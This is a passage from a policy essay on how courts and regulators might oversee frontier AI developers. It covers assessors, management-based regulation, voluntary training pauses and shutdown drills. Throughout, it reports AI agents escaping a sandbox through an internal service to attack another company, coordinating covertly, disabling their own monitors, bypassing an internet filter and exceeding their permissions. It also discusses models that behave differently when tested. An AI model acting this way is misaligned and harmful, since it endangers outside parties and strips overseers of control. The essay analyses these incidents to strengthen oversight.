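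An order against OpenAI could fail in the same way if the assessor checked only whether the company had a monitoring system and a written procedure for alarms. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alarm and made a decision, so the procedure would have looked sound. The assessor would have had to read the agents' messages and question the decision. Two years between assessments would also be too long, since the agents went from their first note to the attack in two months. A better order would require OpenAI to send the assessor every serious alarm as it occurred, and would let the assessor report directly to the judge.

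### Courts and regulators

A court can act quickly at the start of a case. In April 2026 an anonymous woman suing OpenAI applied on a Friday for a temporary order blocking one user from ChatGPT, and gave notice of a hearing the following Monday (Doe, 2026, *Ex Parte Application for TRO*). A state can also ask for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until trial. In California, if a statute authorises the injunction and the state shows that it will probably win, the court presumes that the public interest outweighs the harm to the company, though the company can rebut that presumption.

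California made a formal accusation sooner than the European Commission. Bonta sued about 18 weeks after the attack ended, while the Commission had announced no finding by early December. But a trial and appeals could easily take years. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every four months. If that continues, they will grow 64-fold during a two-year case, and the judge would be writing rules for models very different from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

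Few judges know how to secure a sandbox, and the experts who testify usually work for one side. A California judge can appoint a neutral expert, and can keep control of the case after judgment to revise the order. The 2002 judgment in the American antitrust case against Microsoft provides a more ambitious model. It gave a committee of three software experts access to Microsoft's source code and staff, at the company's expense. Microsoft chose one member, the government chose another, and those two chose the third. The judgment was supposed to last five years but ran until 2011, largely because Microsoft was slow to produce accurate technical documents for its competitors. The committee helped the judge recognise when the work was inadequate but could not make Microsoft do it faster.

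Courts have an advantage in getting evidence about past events. Discovery would let California question the staff who let the June test continue, and a judge can punish a company for hiding or destroying records. Myrow reports that 15 other states have also demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told her that discovery might produce a fuller account of what happened. But discovery covers only the matters in dispute and ends with the case, so it can't replace a regulator that sees new models as developers build them.

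Judges are also better protected from political pressure than most officials. California's attorney general is elected, and the state depends heavily on the companies he oversees. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and notes that the money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but a future attorney general might not. Once a case has begun, the judge has to rule on it regardless of how the ruling affects the state's budget.

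The parties can still settle, as happens in most cases of this kind. A settlement could put safeguards and an independent assessor in place years before a final judgment. It could also leave the 80 incidents secret, because OpenAI would have an obvious reason to ask for confidentiality. Bonta could make a public account of those incidents a condition of settling, so that other developers could check their own tests for the same failures.

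## What happens to an order inside the developer

After a judge or minister signs an order, the developer's employees have to carry it out. In a company with thousands of staff, the engineers who configure the test machines may never read the order, and may work instead from a task list that someone else drew up from a lawyer's memo.

### From the lawyers to the engineers

Suppose a court forbids a developer to test hacking agents on any machine with "a direct route to the internet". The judge wants to make sure that the agents cannot attack strangers. The order might pass through the company like this:

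| Who handles the order | What they do with it | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Decide what counts as a "direct route" and write a memo | The judge's broader purpose, if a narrow reading is easier to defend |
| Senior managers | Name a person responsible and set a deadline | The authority to delay a valuable model |
| Project managers | Turn the memo into a list of tasks | The reason for each task |
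| Engineers | Cut the test machines off from the internet | Indirect routes that nobody put on the list |
| Researchers | Run the tests and ask for exceptions | The protection itself, if exceptions accumulate |
| Staff on call | Decide which alarms matter | Warnings about anything the order did not mention |

The order can fail even if everyone in this chain is careful and honest. In July 2026, OpenAI's sandbox already had no direct route to the internet, but its agents escaped through an internal service that fetched software for them. Obeying this order exactly would not have stopped them from attacking Hugging Face.

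The reports going back up the chain have a similar weakness. The engineers tick off their tasks, the project manager tells the lawyers that the list is complete, and the lawyers tell the court that the company has complied. An engineer who suspects that the software service offers a way out has nowhere on the list to record that. Lawyers may even advise staff not to put such doubts in writing, in case they come out in discovery.

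A court could reduce these losses with little effort by stating the order's purpose beside the instruction and requiring the engineer who builds the control to read both and explain in writing how the control might fail. But the engineer also needs time to look for failures, and managers may prefer to spend that time on work the court can see.

### Work that officials can count

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained this preference in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They modelled an employee with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the tasks compete for the employee's time, a larger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity or teaching clear writing.

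Now take a safety team with 50 hours a week and two tasks. It can run a list of tests whose results go to the regulator, or it can read through agents' transcripts in search of dangers that nobody has listed. Suppose that each task uncovers a number of serious problems equal to the square root of the hours spent on it, so that the first hours are the most productive. If the team values a problem found by the listed tests *w* times as much as one found by open searching, it will choose the hours that maximise

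w√(test hours) + √(search hours)

The team splits its time best when one more hour of testing is worth as much to it as one more hour of searching, which happens when test hours divided by search hours equals w².

| Value of a tested problem (w) | Test hours | Search hours | Problems from tests | Problems from searching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 9.5 |
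| 7 | 49 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

If managers promote people almost entirely for test results, as in the last row, the regulator sees the tests find 40 per cent more problems than before. But the team as a whole finds 20 per cent fewer, and the problems it misses are ones that nobody thought to list, like the message board at OpenAI.

The example assumes that the hours are fixed and that both kinds of problem are equally serious. A developer that responded to a new requirement by hiring more people could avoid the loss, and some listed tests are valuable enough to justify shifting effort towards them. But skilled safety staff are scarce, so a regulator that demands more paperwork from them should assume that it is taking their time away from other work.

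Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when important work is hard to measure, an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage with little or no bonus for the measurable part. They also concluded that an employer can put the measurable tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure tasks in another, so that they don't compete for one person's time. A developer could do this by giving transcript reading to a group that has no listed tests to run.

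### Procedures that drift away from the work

A developer can also add a safety procedure and leave the engineers' daily work almost unchanged. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan called this *decoupling* in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. When those structures get in the way of the work, managers keep them but loosen their connection to it. They avoid inspecting the work too closely and trust that everyone is acting in good faith.

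Their article presented a theory, with examples such as schools and hospitals, and did not measure how common decoupling is. The idea is still useful for AI because decoupling does not require deception. A developer could set up a safety review board whose members sincerely read every submission, but the researchers might decide what to run before it meets. An auditor would still find a charter, minutes and a complete set of approvals.

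Officials can look for decoupling by asking when a procedure last changed a decision. A review board that has approved 200 experiments in a row may have received 200 good proposals, or it may have no influence. An auditor could find out by asking researchers which experiments they dropped or redesigned because they expected the board to object. If nobody can name one, the board probably has no influence.

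The German carmaker Volkswagen deliberately went much further. It fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as speed and steering-wheel position. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The cars passed the test, but the company was breaking the law, which banned such devices because they defeat the purpose of testing.

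Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a repair that did little. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after American regulators said they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The regulators succeeded because they had a measurement from outside the official test and could keep new models off the market.

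Volkswagen's engineers had to write code that recognised an emissions test, and investigators could find that code. Similar evidence would help with AI but is harder to get, because a model may recognise a test without a separate piece of code for doing so, and without anyone at the company having intended it. An equivalent of measuring a car's emissions on the road would also help. The closest is to compare the model's behaviour in tests with logs of its ordinary use, which the developer would have to keep and hand over.

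### The argument that outsiders cannot order safety

Better measurement can expose a company that is cheating, but some critics think the deeper problem is that a company may not know how to make its product safe and may be unable to learn from outsiders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this case in his November 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Amber, an investor in a company that builds trading drones, asks Coral, a security expert, to advise the company's leader on making the drones secure, but Coral thinks the attempt is hopeless.

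Yudkowsky, in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, applied similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. He wrote it in the same month and published it in 2022. The argument in the two texts has five premises:

1. Making a new kind of system robust requires a rare skill when something is searching for its weak points, whether a hacker or the system's own learning process. Yudkowsky calls the skill *security mindset*, the ability to find the shaky assumption in an argument that a system is safe. Guarding against attacks one can already imagine, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is enough only where others have worked out good practice.
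2. People who lack the skill cannot recognise it in others. They therefore cannot tell a real expert from someone who talks soberly about risk.
3. Nobody can add robustness at the end. It affects the whole design and rules out many attractive features. Coral's "very, very optimistic" minimum is 50 per cent more development time or two more years, whichever is less.
4. The expert must therefore win many expensive arguments. An adviser whom investors have imposed on a company soon runs out of influence, so the expert has to be a founder or have comparable authority.
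5. Nobody knows how to write the skill down as instructions that other people could follow.

A company whose leaders neither understand the problem nor want to hear about it will therefore not produce a safe system, however good the advice. Coral also puts the odds against the drone company's success at a million to one, and supposes that tactful advice improves them fivefold, to 200,000 to one. This raises the chance of success from 0.0001 to 0.0005 per cent. The same improvement would take a project with a 15 per cent chance to 47 per cent. On this view, outside help is valuable only to projects that were already reasonably competent.

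Neither text is about regulators. The argument extends to them only if a government is in the same position as the investors' adviser. The comparison is fair on expertise, and perhaps generous to governments, since most officials know less about models than Coral knows about security. The fifth premise is an even bigger problem for a government than for an adviser, because a law has to consist of instructions that other people can follow.

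The comparison is weak on authority, because Coral has to persuade the drone company's leader, whereas a regulator can fine him and a judge can hold him in contempt. Legal authority gives a reluctant leader a reason to want a safer product but not the understanding to build one, so much of the argument still applies to an order such as "make this model safe". It applies much less to an order to stop, because a government can insist that a company switch off a model without winning a technical debate about how to improve it.

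The evidence for the first two premises is thin. Coral's main example is the many websites that make users add capitals, numbers and punctuation to their passwords, which encourages "Password1!" instead of something long and hard to guess. She concludes that nobody near those companies could recognise an expert. But in June 2017, guidelines from the US standards agency NIST had advised against such rules. Specialists had therefore turned part of their skill into an instruction any programmer could follow, which counts against the fifth premise. Many websites ignored the advice for years, which supports Coral's pessimism about leaders who see no reason to listen.

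The description of the leader also only partly fits today's frontier developers. He dislikes any talk of danger and plans to think about security after the prototype works, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic employ many safety researchers and their leaders have publicly warned of catastrophe. Yudkowsky would answer that worrying about danger doesn't make a company able to prevent it. In 2017 he thought that neither OpenAI nor DeepMind was close to having the necessary mindset, and that a company could hire people who only made reassuring statements and not notice the difference. The warnings OpenAI missed in May and June 2026 are evidence for his view, since its staff saw agents using forbidden channels and did not grasp what that meant.

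### What imposed rules have changed

Governments have forced technical industries to do things the industries said they could not do. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by about 90 per cent within roughly five years, though nobody had a proven way to do it. The companies protested and won several extensions. But most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975, and the industry met the limits for two of the pollutants in the early 1980s. Inspectors could measure a car's emissions directly, so Congress did not need to understand catalysts.

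Frontier AI has no equivalent of exhaust emissions to measure, so a closer comparison is with management-based regulation, the approach behind California's requirement that developers write their own frameworks. *Are management-based regulations effective* (Bennear, 2007) examined laws of this kind that 14 American states adopted for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. The laws required each plant to review its production and set its own goals and procedures for reducing risk.

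Bennear followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared the changes at plants under the laws with the changes at other plants. If releases fell by 100,000 pounds at plants under the laws and by 70,000 pounds at the others, for instance, the estimated effect of the laws would be a cut of 30,000 pounds. She found that plants under the laws made larger cuts in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report an earlier estimate by Bennear that the difference in cuts was nearly 60,000 pounds.

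This is evidence against the claim that nobody can order an organisation to manage its risks better. Outsiders who knew little about a particular factory made its managers look for improvements, and many found some. But the study has limits that matter for AI. States chose whether to pass these laws, so those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways. The plants also reported their own data. Pounds are a crude measure of danger, because a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another.

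Other rules may also explain part of such results. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, point out that chemicals covered by the federal Clean Air Act made up about half of all reported toxic releases by weight. They also found that the official database mislabelled many of these chemicals, so earlier researchers who tried to account for the Act may have failed. They corrected the labels and separated out the chemicals that other rules covered.

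One study examined a related group of state programmes, which offered plants technical help, grants and awards, and in some states imposed reporting fees and penalties. None required a plant to pollute less. Across nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years, the programmes cut the average plant's annual releases by 11 to 15 per cent. Plants responded to the fees and penalties only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. According to the earlier paper *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, better monitoring can raise or lower the releases that companies report, depending on whether officials can check the figures. A rise in reported incidents at an AI developer could therefore mean worse conduct or more honest reporting.

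The planning laws also had an advantage that AI regulators may lack. Coglianese and Nash, summarising a conference of researchers and officials, explain that planning makes managers look for changes that help both the environment and the company's profits. A factory that wastes less of an expensive solvent, for example, saves money. Some AI precautions also benefit the developer, such as preventing an agent from deleting a customer's files. But waiting two months to investigate a strange test result only costs the developer money, and requiring a plan does little to change that.

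Conference participants doubted that planning duties alone could bring about large investments or a different business strategy. The effects of the programmes they reviewed ranged from clearly positive to none. In one federal scheme for metal finishers, many of the improvements had happened before the scheme began. Participants disagreed about whether managers' attitudes or actions mattered more. If attitudes matter more, a company that adopts a system under pressure may simply "go through the motions", much as Meyer and Rowan described and Yudkowsky would predict.

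The evidence suggests that outsiders can successfully order a company to look for problems, and that a company that looks will often fix the ones that are cheap to fix. Outsiders have had less success ordering fundamental, expensive changes whose results they could not measure.

Measuring success is especially difficult for rare disasters. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) warns that an offshore oil company can reduce ordinary worker injuries with little effect on the risk of an explosion. A developer could similarly reduce its chatbot's rude or inaccurate answers and learn nothing about whether its agents might attack another company. The National Academies also acknowledge that a rule against rare catastrophes is hard to evaluate, because years without one may be due to good regulation or luck.

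### The orders most likely to survive

The same report suggests how to choose between kinds of order. Where engineers understand the cause of a failure, a regulator can require the remedy. For example, American and Canadian officials require pipeline companies to protect steel pipes from corrosion with a weak electric current, because the method works almost everywhere. Where causes interact in ways that differ from site to site, regulators instead require companies to identify and manage their own risks, and add specific rules for the dangers that regulators understand.

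For AI, few remedies are as well understood as the current on a steel pipe, but several useful instructions do not require anyone to understand why a model misbehaves:

| Order | What the staff must be able to do | How an outsider can check | How the purpose can still get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop using a model | Find every copy and switch it off | Try to use it, and compare records from the data centres | The company moves the work to a similar model |
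| Report certain events | Recognise them and write them down | Compare reports with the original logs | Staff do not see the event as one of those listed |
| Separate two duties | Give them to people with different managers | Read the organisation chart and interview both people | The second person always agrees with the first |
| Install a named safeguard | Build it and keep it running | Attack it in a test | The model finds a way round it |
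| Make the model safe | Solve a problem that nobody has solved | No agreed method exists | The company defines safety as whatever it has achieved |

Developers carry out orders to stop best because these orders need little interpretation and no rare skills. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours, even though it disagreed with the order. An order to report works well if it names events that staff can recognise without judging how serious they are. The requirement to report serious incidents did not oblige anyone to notice the message board at OpenAI in May, but a requirement to report any message between agents that were supposed to work alone would have caught it.

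Reporting a risk does not by itself make anyone act on it. Mehta considers this gap between discovery and action one of the two main weaknesses of AI governance. He proposes sending reports to groups of government and outside experts who would agree in advance what to do about each kind of finding, such as disconnecting a network or withdrawing access. Agreeing early is sensible because people make such decisions badly when a valuable test is half finished. The developer would still have to accept the group's decision, and Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot.

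Separating duties, as Holmström and Milgrom's advice about dividing jobs suggests, addresses a conflict of interest without requiring officials to judge the science. A court could order that whoever decides whether to resume a suspended test must not belong to the team running it or earn a bonus from the model's release. This rule would have helped at OpenAI on 27 June only if the person deciding also understood the alarm, but someone with nothing to gain from finishing the test would have had more reason to spend an afternoon reading the agents' messages.

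### What the companies stopped without an order

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026 without an order from a regulator or court. Several of these pauses involved reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

| Date made public | Company | What it stopped |
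|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run, until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Hacking tests run by outside firms, and its riskier reinforcement learning environments, for several weeks |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models |
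| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic announced its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The causes of OpenAI's September pause are less clear. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter on internet addresses and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Both may have contributed. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

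These decisions count against the most pessimistic version of Yudkowsky's argument. People inside both companies recognised a danger, gave up valuable work because of it, and acted faster than any government did. They could also be more precise than a government, since an official would have struggled to single out Anthropic's riskier training environments, which only the company could identify.

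OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the most striking. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. OpenAI's competitors had strong new models, including one that Anthropic had released six days earlier. But commercial and safety interests were more aligned than usual in this case. Businesses do not want an agent that exceeds its permissions, so OpenAI might have lost customers by releasing it. A model that obeyed its users perfectly but was also very good at helping terrorists would be a harder test of the company's restraint.

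The pauses also came amid some outside pressure. By late September, OpenAI faced questions from the European Commission, a Senate inquiry and a Federal Trade Commission investigation. The company may have stopped partly to avoid an order, a motive that outsiders would find hard to distinguish from caution.

All the pauses also followed a discovery or an incident. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, and 23 days later an agent in one of its training runs got past the filter. This suggests that the company's judgement about when to resume was less reliable than its decision to stop, although the new controls from the August pause may have prevented something worse. Competition encourages companies to resume too early, and the company alone decides when it has done enough.

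An outside order could therefore be most useful at the end of a voluntary pause. A regulator could accept the developer's decision about what to stop, record it, and make the conditions for resuming binding, much as the Commission can already do with developers' commitments under the AI Act. The objection is that companies would be less willing to pause if doing so could create a legal obligation. Regulators could partly address this by making only the safety conditions binding and having them expire on a set date unless officials justify keeping them.

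### Stopping a system that the company does not fully control

All of this assumes that the developer can stop its models when it decides to. Six days after OpenAI thought it had shut down all the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face, it found one more version of them. Even a willing company can therefore fail to carry out a simple order without knowing it.

Finding every copy of a model gets harder as the number of copies grows. Suppose a model is running in 40 places inside a company and staff have a 98 per cent chance of finding each copy. If these chances are independent, staff have only a 45 per cent chance of finding them all (0.98^40). With a 99.9 per cent chance for each copy, the overall chance would be 96 per cent. The best way to reach that level is to keep a complete register of running models from the start, because searching for them during an emergency is much less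 reliable.

A register is not enough if agents can switch off the systems that monitor them, as OpenAI has admitted some of its agents could. A manager who orders a shutdown and sees no activity on the monitoring system cannot be sure that the agents have stopped. The company needs evidence the agents cannot tamper with, such as the data centre's own measurements of electricity use. Those measurements show whether the chips are working but not which model is running on them, so they are most useful when the company stops all work on a group of machines.

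Lack of control also creates a legal problem. American judges generally do not hold a party in civil contempt for failing to do something it cannot do, although the party has to produce evidence that it cannot. A developer that had kept poor records of its models could truthfully tell the judge that it had done its best. Courts and regulators can avoid this by ordering developers in advance to keep the register, store the shutdown credentials where agents cannot get them, and show that the procedure works.

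Officials could use unannounced drills to check whether a company can shut down a model. They would name a model, record how long the company took to stop every copy, and compare its account with records from the data centres and cloud companies. A drill would not require the staff to agree that the model was dangerous or the officials to understand how it works. A drill on a cooperative model would still reveal little about one that tried to avoid shutdown, so some drills should use test agents that the staff have told to hide.
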